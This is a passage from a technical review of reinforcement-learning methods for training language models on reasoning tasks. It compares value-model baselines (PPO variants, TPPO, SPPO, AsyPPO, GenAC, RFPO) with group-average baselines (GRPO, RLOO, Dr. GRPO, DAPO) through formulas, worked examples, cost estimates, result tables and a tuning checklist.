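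In the small test, removing normalisation barely changed the training reward but improved accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The benefit was modest on a larger problem set that the policy had not yet mastered. This may explain why Hu and colleagues could train stably on 129,000 problems with normalisation.

### Showing the value model the answer

The value model is used only during training, so it can be given information that the policy doesn't get. In BPCO, this can be the reference answer. A value model can judge a half-finished solution to 17 × 24 more easily if its input includes 408, because it doesn't have to work out the answer. The true value of the partial solution stays the same, since the prompt already determines the answer.

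*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a rule for what extra input the value model can use. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the extra input does not depend on the token being evaluated, given the text before it. The reference answer, a grading rubric and other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but later tokens from the same response, its reward and any feedback on it do not. If the value model were given the response's reward, it would predict that reward exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

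They tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with λ = 1, so the extra information could affect the policy only by making the baseline less noisy.

- On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, the value model saw the reference answer. The policy's gain over training with an ordinary value model was small when it sampled eight responses per prompt.
- On a task about predicting a program's input or output, the value model saw the other three responses in the group and their rewards. The ordinary value model did slightly worse than a group average, while the better-informed one beat both.
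- On Sudoku, the value model saw the solved grid. This produced the largest gain, probably because judging a half-filled grid otherwise means solving much of the puzzle.

Explained variance rose most on Sudoku and least on the puzzles with eight responses, in line with the gains in reward. But these are rewards on the training tasks, and gains there may not carry over to other problems. In a small test by Qi and colleagues, showing the value model the answers made the training reward rise faster, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME peaked earlier and then declined. When they used 40,300 problems, the answers improved both measures. Official solutions also helped slightly, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one. In a task with rubric-based rewards, showing the value model the rubric raised explained variance without improving the policy's results.

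*Le Critique* also offers a way to limit the damage from a poor value model. Its TETHER method mixes the value model's prediction with the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, $\bar R_{\text{others}}$:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the mixture that would have best predicted that batch's rewards, and a running average of these fits sets $\rho$ for the next batch. Fitting $\rho$ on earlier batches keeps the baseline independent of the rewards it is compared with. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks tested. It did better than the group average on two tasks, about the same on one and worse on Sudoku.

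### Choosing λ for the policy

BPCO's last step sets the policy's λ according to response length, with an α of 0.4. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the useful range of λ can be narrow. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99989 clearly raised the reward on the reasoning puzzles, for both ordinary and better-informed value models. At that setting, about 40% of the final reward still reaches the first token's advantage in a full-length response, which corresponds to an α of about 1.1.

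Many earlier comparisons tried only λ = 1 and much lower values such as 0.95, so a team that saw 0.95 fail could wrongly conclude that any bootstrapping hurts. The new comparison is small, with two runs per setting on one task.

### Predicting changes in value

Even a value model with good average accuracy can miss the effect of a single step. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether a standard value model could tell if the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a response. The paper estimated the true values by having the policy finish each partial response 128 times. The value model got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the value model predicted a slight rise.

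Tracking-value PPO (TPPO) builds these changes into the value model. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds of success after a token depends only on how much more likely that token is in successful continuations than in failed ones:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{correct})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{wrong})}$$

If the value is 0.25 and the next token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds of success rise from 1:3 to 1:1 and the value becomes 0.5. TPPO's value model outputs one number per position. It adds up the numbers so far to get the log-odds of success, then converts the total to a probability. It learns only from final rewards, using cross-entropy instead of squared error, and needs no extra rollouts.

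The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt during training.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

Plain PPO did not collapse in these runs, which limited training responses to 8,192 tokens, so VAPO had fewer problems to fix. TPPO also improved on PPO with one response per prompt, by 7.5 points on the 8-billion-parameter base model and 10.1 points on Qwen3-4B. On a set of recent coding problems, a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 61.9% to 73.1% with TPPO but fell to 57.6% with PPO.

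Better tracking of changes may not be the main reason for these gains. When Wang and colleagues trained value models on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's design raised the share of changes whose direction was predicted correctly only from 50.7% to 52.7%. The share of advantages with the correct sign rose much more, by 15 to 20 points over PPO. With λ = 1 and rewards of 0 and 1, an advantage is the reward minus the prediction, so any prediction between 0 and 1 gives the right sign. Some of this improvement could therefore come from bounding the predictions, as BPCO does.

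An ablation suggests that the running total still matters. A standard value model with bounded outputs and cross-entropy loss beat plain PPO, but TPPO beat both. The running total did badly with squared error loss, so the design seems to depend on cross-entropy loss.

### Results against group averages

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with a group average, using the same number of rollouts and the same DPPO update for both. The group method sampled 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO used 16 times as many prompts and sampled one response for each.

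On the 40,300 mathematics problems, BPCO did better than the group method with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also did better with one 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well with another. With rubric-based rewards, BPCO learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up.

They also compared BPCO with an older recipe that had separate λ values and a length-based λ, but not bounded predictions or unnormalised advantages. On one of the 30-billion-parameter models, the older recipe stopped improving on the 2025 AIME after 100 steps.

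Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematical and rubric-based rewards, and that BPCO requires a known range of rewards. Comparing methods at the same number of rollouts also doesn't account for the computation and memory that the value model needs.

Shen and colleagues tested their recipe, S3AC, on much larger models. It combines their pretraining method with λ = 1 for the value model, a length-based λ for the policy and MiniMax's CISPO update. The table compares its average scores with those of the best method without a value model.

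| Model | Responses per prompt | Best without a value model | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, 397B | 8 | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35B | 8 | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35B | 1 | 70.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 16 | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 1 | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 16 | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 1 | 30.4% | 29.8% |

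The value model helped most on the 35-billion-parameter model with one response per prompt. Without several responses to the same prompt to compare, the two competing methods used the batch's average reward as the baseline, which ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. Both improved at first and then declined, while S3AC kept most of its gains. The paper does not measure how much results vary between repeated runs, so the small differences on the 1.5-billion-parameter models may be noise.

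### Using the value model to choose problems

The value model's prediction from the prompt alone estimates how hard a problem is for the current policy. Shen and colleagues use it to select problems before spending any computation on responses. Their method combines the predicted chance of success $p_c$ with the policy's record of $S$ successes in $N$ attempts:

$$\hat p = \frac{S+3p_c}{N+3}$$

The prediction counts as much as three attempts, and older attempts gradually lose weight. The run then accepts a problem with probability

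$$a = 0.3 + 0.7\times 4\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

A problem with an estimated success rate of 0.5 is always selected, while one at 0.1 is selected 55% of the time. The minimum selection probability of 0.3 allows training to return to problems that currently seem too easy or too hard.

On the 35-billion-parameter model, this selection raised the best average score from 79.0% to 80.5% with eight responses per prompt, and from 74.4% to 76.9% with one. The run also discarded fewer responses because of groups in which every response earned the same reward. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the gains were only 0.2 points. Even without this selection, S3AC scored 2.6 points above the group method on the larger model, so most of its advantage there came from other parts of the recipe.

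### A checklist

Current software can still come with older settings. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* uses λ = 0.95 for both the policy and the value model, normalises advantages and trains the policy from the first step. It also measures explained variance against bootstrapped returns. Separate λ values, a length-based λ and value-model warm-up are available but turned off.

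For long solutions with a single final reward, the evidence supports working through the changes in this order:

1. **Start the value model from the base model or the policy.** A reward model scores unfinished text too low, which can make responses shrink.
2. **Bound its predictions to the range of the rewards, and start the new output layer with small weights.** This prevents impossible values and keeps that layer from dominating the first updates.
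3. **Train it on observed rewards, with λ = 1.** Bootstrapped targets let it learn from its own mistakes.
4. **Pretrain it before updating the policy, and include long correct solutions if any are available.** Stop when the loss on held-out responses levels off, to avoid overfitting.
5. **Measure explained variance against observed rewards.** A high score against bootstrapped targets can hide useless predictions.
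6. **Give the value model a higher learning rate or more updates than the policy.** Published recipes use two to ten times the policy's learning rate, so that the predictions keep up as the policy changes.
7. **Start with λ = 1 for the policy too, then try a length-based λ with α between about 0.4 and 1.5.** A fixed 0.95 removes the final reward from most of a long response, while λ = 1 can be noisy in small batches.
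8. **Leave the advantages unnormalised.** Otherwise, noise grows as the policy masters its problems.
9. **Show the value model the reference answer, and track accuracy on held-out problems.** On a small problem set, the faster learning can turn into overfitting.
10. **If the value model still does worse than a group average, mix the two baselines.** The group average then limits the harm from poor predictions early in the run.

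## Replacing the value model with a group average

Most of the recipes in the previous section try to correct errors in a value model's predictions, but GRPO has no value model. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping it: the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score.

GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage

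$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar R = \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for the response, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The clipped update then uses these advantages. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question in that paper, but groups of 8 or 16 are now common.

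Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

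### Leaving out a response's own reward

The group average includes the reward of the response being scored, so a correct response raises its own baseline. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by averaging the rewards of only the other $G-1$ responses. Kool and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models.

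In the example, one of the other seven responses is correct from the point of view of a correct response, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. A wrong response gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Both are 8/7 times the Dr. GRPO values. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this holds for any group. If $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline,

$$R_i-\bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

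Including a response's own reward in the group average therefore only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, which a slightly higher learning rate can undo. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because the divisor differs between prompts.

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO (correct, wrong) | Dr. GRPO (correct, wrong) | RLOO (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.88, −0.13 | 1.00, −0.14 |
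| 2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.86, −0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.57, −0.57 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How good the baseline is

A group average needs no training, warm-up or choice of λ. As Wei and colleagues point out, it also avoids the bias that a value model's errors can add to the advantages. The average adjusts as the policy changes, because each new group comes from a recent version of the policy.

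The average has sampling error. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, the average reward of seven other responses has a standard deviation of 0.16. But the reward of a single response has a standard deviation of 0.43, so most of the noise in the advantage comes from the reward itself. Using the average instead of the exact success rate raises the variance of the RLOO advantage by only 14% with groups of eight and 7% with groups of sixteen.

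Even a perfect value model could therefore be only slightly better than the group average at the start of a response. It can help more later in the response, where its predictions change with the text. It can also help by letting a training run sample one response for each of many prompts.

### One advantage for every token

Suppose a response to 17 × 24 gives 58 for 17 × 4, then corrects it to 68 and reaches the correct answer, 408. GRPO gives every token in the response the same positive advantage, including the 58. If another response does both multiplications correctly but adds the products incorrectly, its correct steps get the same negative advantage as the mistake.

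These errors cancel only over many samples. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, but only 10% of the time after a particular mistake, it takes 16 responses with that mistake before the mistake's average advantage is two standard errors below zero. Many steps in a long solution appear in only one response.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that gives credit to individual steps. A learned reward model scores each step, and the method normalises these scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This version requires training the reward model as an additional network, and DeepSeek later avoided such models for reasoning tasks.

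### Groups that teach nothing

For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, all the rewards in a group are the same, and the group gives no gradient, with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen give no gradient. The same percentages apply at a 95% success rate, where these groups give no gradient because every answer in them is correct.

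Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With a group size of eight, 44% of groups would be uninformative. Increasing the group size to 16 would reduce this to 32%, and increasing it to 64 would reduce it to 17%. The model failed all 64 attempts or succeeded in all 64 on 11% of the problems, and larger groups would help little with those.

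The proportion also changes during training. *DAPO* reports that more and more groups became entirely correct, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier. Its solution, *dynamic sampling*, discards groups in which all or none of the responses are correct and draws more prompts until the batch is full. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain among five changes added in turn.

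Dynamic sampling requires extra generation. If a fraction $s$ of groups is uninformative, filling a batch takes $1/(1-s)$ times as many groups. With groups of eight, that is 1.8 times as many for Big-Math and three times as many if every problem has a 5% success rate. This factor rises as the policy masters its problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick that redrew uninformative groups, sampling rose 3.5-fold.

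DAPO reports that total training time hardly changed, because its system had to wait for the longest responses anyway and training needed fewer steps. This argument applies to elapsed time when some hardware would otherwise sit idle. Using idle hardware doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated, and a system that already keeps its hardware busy would take longer per step.

Leaving uninformative groups out of the loss takes less compute than replacing them. These groups add nothing to the gradient, but they still count toward the denominator when the loss is averaged over the batch. If all groups are equally long and 44% are uninformative, including them makes the update 44% smaller. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that leaving them out raised the level at which performance eventually flattened, as did dropping problems from later passes once their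 pass rate reached 90%.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling favours problems of medium difficulty. A group of eight is informative 34% of the time at a 5% success rate, compared with 99% at 50%. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have contributed nothing. The objection is really that dynamic sampling uses its extra computation on new prompts, whereas *Reinforce-Ada* uses it to sample the hard ones more.

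Sampling more responses to hard problems takes a lot of compute. Bay and Yearick calculate how many responses a group needs for GRPO's average update to be 95% as large as it would be with a very large group. The group needs 11 responses for a problem with a 50% success rate and 69 for one with a 5% success rate.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems, because their rewards vary least. In large groups, the weight on a small improvement in the success rate $p$ is

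$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. The policy then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the problems instead of the average success rate.

Extreme problems still don't dominate the update. With rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick show that a group's contribution to the gradient is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of correct and wrong responses. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. Going from four correct responses out of eight to one therefore reduces the factor from 0.50 to 0.33 with division, and from 0.25 to 0.11 without it.

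Small groups weaken the bias further, because most groups on extreme problems are uninformative. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 17.0% of the gradient with division and 14.3% without.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, but the results give little evidence about whether this bias hurts. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length covered earlier, which is a more likely reason for the change in length.

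*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to each problem. It proves, in a simplified model, that the curvature of the expected reward on a problem is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. When the variance is low, the reward changes more smoothly as the weights change, so a larger step is safe. The theory assumes that each problem has exactly one correct response and, for the main comparison, that updates on different problems don't interfere.

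In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, training accuracy after 300 updates was about 3 points higher with division on easy problems and about 7 points higher on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was within the variation between runs. These results suggest that division helps most when success rates differ widely between problems.

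Another small test slightly favours leaving it out. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. GRPO scored 52.6%, while two runs of Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%. This is weak evidence because the two Dr. GRPO runs differ by 1.5 points, nearly as much as the larger gain over GRPO (1.8 points).

The division matters more when rewards are continuous rather than just 0 or 1, because it can turn meaningless differences into strong signals. Two responses with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if their rewards were 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues used Dr. GRPO in their main control experiments for this reason.

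Removing the division by the standard deviation can also cause problems when a run adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average, but without the division it never did. Tool-calling accuracy was about the same, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. GDPO's method normalises each reward separately, which raised correct formatting to 81% and accuracy to 32.8%.

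### Averages over the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's average reward and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. All the problems in a batch then share the same divisor, so their relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO.

They argue that dividing by a group's own standard deviation makes advantages explode when the group's rewards are nearly identical. But *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantages cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, or 2.65 for a group of eight. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can produce larger ones. If 99% of groups are uninformative and each of the rest is evenly split between correct and wrong responses, the standard deviation over the batch is 0.05. The correct responses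 in the split groups then get advantages of 10, and the wrong ones get −10. Qi and colleagues raised a similar objection to batch normalisation with a value model.

The reported gains from using the batch's standard deviation are mostly modest. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on MATH problems, their method scored higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME (21.0% to 19.0%) but slightly lower on MATH-500 (72% to 73%). To test overfitting, they trained on only 30 AIME problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the 2025 AIME, while their method reached 71% and 2.5%. The 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so 2.5% is less than one correct answer per attempt at the exam, on average.

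Larger comparisons also found little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared group normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation, and chose batch normalisation as "marginally better". Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or response length between similar options. With rewards of 0 and 1, the choice of divisor therefore seems to matter less than the number of informative groups.

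REINFORCE++ also has a version that samples one response per prompt and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline. This baseline is the same for easy and hard problems. If the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the batch average is 0.5. A correct answer to an easy problem then gets an advantage of 0.5 before normalisation, although its exact advantage is 0.1. The variance of the advantages is 0.25, compared with 0.09 if the baseline were each problem's success rate.

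When trained with rewards from a learned reward model, this version scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt. It may be less suitable for reasoning, since Shen and colleagues saw a decline with batch-average baselines. For complex tasks such as using tools over several turns, Hu and colleagues recommend sampling a group and subtracting its average.

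## What a value model costs and when it pays

Because a group average is already a good baseline, a value model has to earn back its memory, computation and tuning.

### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a common set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps.

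| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 512 GB |
| Value model of equal size | 16 | 512 GB |
| Frozen reference copy, if the run has a KL penalty | 2 | 64 GB |
| Total | | 1,088 GB |

The policy's 512 GB would fill about six and a half 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs), and the value model needs as many again. These figures exclude the memory needed for generation and for activations, the intermediate results that a network stores to compute gradients. The system described in *DeepSeek-R1* moves networks out of GPU memory between phases of the training loop, but its training phase loads the policy and any value model together.

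### Computation and tuning

*Bringing Value Models Back* counts the arithmetic per token. Reading or generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. GRPO generates each token, recomputes its probability and trains on it, which takes 10 operations per parameter in total. A value model of equal size adds 2 for prediction and 6 for training, so PPO takes 18, or 80% more than GRPO.

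The added time can be much less than 80%. The policy generates tokens one after another, which uses the hardware inefficiently, while a value model processes a finished response in a single pass. On long tasks in a computer terminal, Wei and colleagues estimate that generation takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). If policy training takes the other 20% and the value model needs the same amount, the total rises by about 20%.

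Pretraining the value model takes extra compute once. Wei and colleagues used about 0.5 GPU-hours for their short mathematics problems and about 50 for their terminal tasks.

The effort of tuning is harder to quantify. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close with λ at 1. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical, because PPO needed extra tuning to reach a similar result and the value model took memory and computation.

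The near-tie at λ = 1 is unsurprising, because the value model is then only a baseline. The comparison doesn't cover the settings of λ just below 1 that later recipes use. DeepSeek also argues that long reasoning makes success harder to predict, because later parts of a response may revise or contradict earlier ones.

### Smaller value models

Shrinking the value model is the most direct way to save memory. An experiment in *Bringing Value Models Back* suggests that this might reduce accuracy only slightly. Standard value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict the success of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, ended with similar errors.

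*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) found that a value model can still be too small. One with 1.7 billion parameters could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy, but a 14-billion-parameter policy needed a value model with 4 billion. The paper's method, AsyPPO, averages the predictions of two small value models. Two copies of the same pretrained network made almost identical predictions when trained on the same data, so AsyPPO divides the responses to each prompt between them.

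AsyPPO also uses the gap between the two predictions. It drops the 20% of tokens with the smallest gap from the policy update, on the theory that there is little left to learn from them. It also excludes the 20% with the largest gap from the entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens.

AsyPPO scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average over four mathematics benchmarks, using a 14-billion-parameter policy and two 4-billion-parameter value models. Two 1.7-billion-parameter value models also worked. Compared with PPO using a full-sized value model, AsyPPO lowered peak memory by 20% and cut about 20 seconds from steps of roughly 800 seconds.

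At 16 bytes per parameter, replacing a 14-billion-parameter value model with two 1.7-billion-parameter models should save 38% of the memory for the trained networks. The measured saving is smaller, probably because peak memory also includes activations and other data that don't shrink with the value model.

Some of AsyPPO's accuracy gain comes from its changes to the policy update. In a test that used every sample four times, dropping the tokens where the critics' value estimates differed least added about 6 points by itself. AsyPPO still samples a group of responses for each prompt, and 32 worked well, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed for generation.

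### One value per prompt

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), short for sequence-level PPO, instead gives the value model a simpler task: predicting, from the prompt $x$ alone, the probability $V(x)$ that the policy will solve the problem. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, $R - V(x)$. $V(x)$ serves as the baseline in place of a group average, and because a network predicts it, one response per prompt is enough.

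The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO, value model as large as the policy | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| SPPO, 1.5B value model | n/a | 58.6% |

SPPO matched GRPO's best score with a 5.9-fold speed-up. Much of the speed-up probably comes from generating one response per prompt instead of eight, and the comparison doesn't include GRPO with fewer rollouts per update. Using the smaller value model with the 7-billion-parameter policy lowered peak memory by 12.8%, although at 16 bytes per parameter, memory for the trained networks should fall by 39%.

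The value model's predictions correlated at 0.64 with the policy's true success rates on 200 problems. It predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. When every response to an impossible problem fails, GRPO produces no gradient, but SPPO gives each response an advantage of about −0.5, which adds noise to the update.

Wang and colleagues blame ordinary PPO's poor results on the value model's predictions within each response. Their weakness was that they separated correct solutions from wrong ones only near the end. The advantages of correct solutions shrank to almost nothing there, but that is not a fault in itself, because an accurate value model would also produce tiny advantages once the answer was nearly certain.

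### A value model that reasons

A standard value model makes each prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that this can be too little computation, because judging a half-finished solution may require working out the rest of it. Adding parameters adds few sequential steps, which would explain why the larger value models were no more accurate.

The paper's generative value model, GenAC, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning before it scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. It does this for every segment of the response, and segments average about 120 tokens. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward.

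For every 120 tokens from the policy, GenAC's value model processes those 120 and another 300 of its own, or 3.5 tokens per policy token. At 8 operations per parameter for each token, the value model uses 28 operations per parameter for each policy token. Adding the policy's own 10 gives 38, which is 2.1 times PPO's compute per iteration and 3.8 times GRPO's. By the same count, VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling fresh continuations, would use 4.3 times as much compute as PPO. GenAC could take more than 2.1 times as long to run as PPO, because its value model has to generate most of its tokens one by one.

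Given eight candidate next segments, GenAC picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a standard value model and 12.5% for a random choice. But the training runs used λ = 1, so the predictions served only as a baseline.

Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with GenAC, compared with 50.9% with VC-PPO and 50.0% with GRPO. The GenAC figure comes from one run, while the other two are averages over three runs each, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.2%. GenAC's lead over VC-PPO's average comes entirely from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems, so these results are weak evidence that GenAC is worth double the cost.

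Making five predictions in a long response instead of 33 might be easier to justify, because it would reduce the compute to about 1.2 times PPO's. The paper includes this calculation but no accuracy results for this version.

### Reusing a frozen value model

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), which saves computation by training the value model once and then reusing it. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and a value model with ordinary PPO, using about 560,000 rollouts scored by a verifier. They then froze the value model and continued training the policy, using the value model's prediction at the last token instead of the verifier's reward. Its predictions at earlier tokens still served as the baseline.

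The raw predictions made a poor reward because they favoured short responses. When the policy trained on them, its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. RFPO therefore corrects each prediction for length and uses a fixed threshold to turn it into a reward of 0 or 1. This reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 rollouts used to set the correction and threshold.

After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a verifier and 40.0% at the start. Freezing the value model reduced the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds and peak memory by 9.4 GB on each GPU.

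RFPO can also score responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. With a 4,096-token limit, which cut off about half of its rollouts, RFPO averaged 47.6% on two benchmarks during training and used 264 GPU-hours. PPO with the same limit averaged 46.6% and used 327 GPU-hours. With a 5,120-token limit, PPO reached 48.3% and used 388 GPU-hours.

These savings leave out the compute used to prepare the value model. The policy came from step 700 of the first run and the value model from step 800. At the rate of the 388-hour run, those 100 extra steps took about 130 GPU-hours, twice the 63 that RFPO saved under the shorter limit. Using the frozen value model would save compute overall only if it were reused across several runs.

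Checking mathematics answers takes little time, so the time saved per step comes from freezing the value model, not from replacing the verifier. No run combined a frozen value model with verifier rewards for every rollout, so the runs don't show whether replacing the verifier is worthwhile. Replacing it could be more useful for tasks whose outcomes are slow or expensive to check.

The same experiments are relevant to DeepSeek's argument about revisions. When the value model ranked attempts at the same problem, it did little better than chance 256 tokens into the responses. At 4,096 tokens, it scored a correct attempt above a wrong one 84% of the time.

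Li and colleagues also traced the instability in their earlier PPO runs to making 2 to 16 updates on each batch. Making a single update on the whole batch fixed it, so the policy update may cause some of the tuning effort usually blamed on the value model.

### The effect of batch size

Most of these methods were compared with GRPO at only one batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (November 2026), Wei and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per update in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

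In each comparison, both methods used the same starting policy, policy objective and number of rollouts per update. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO usually sampled 16. PPO set λ by response length, with an α of 0.1 for heavy bootstrapping and 0.5 or 1.5 for lighter bootstrapping. The value models for the language tasks also received reference answers or grading tests as input. In mathematics, removing that information changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

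The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The terminal runs trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by running commands, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The table shows average test scores in percent.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
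| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

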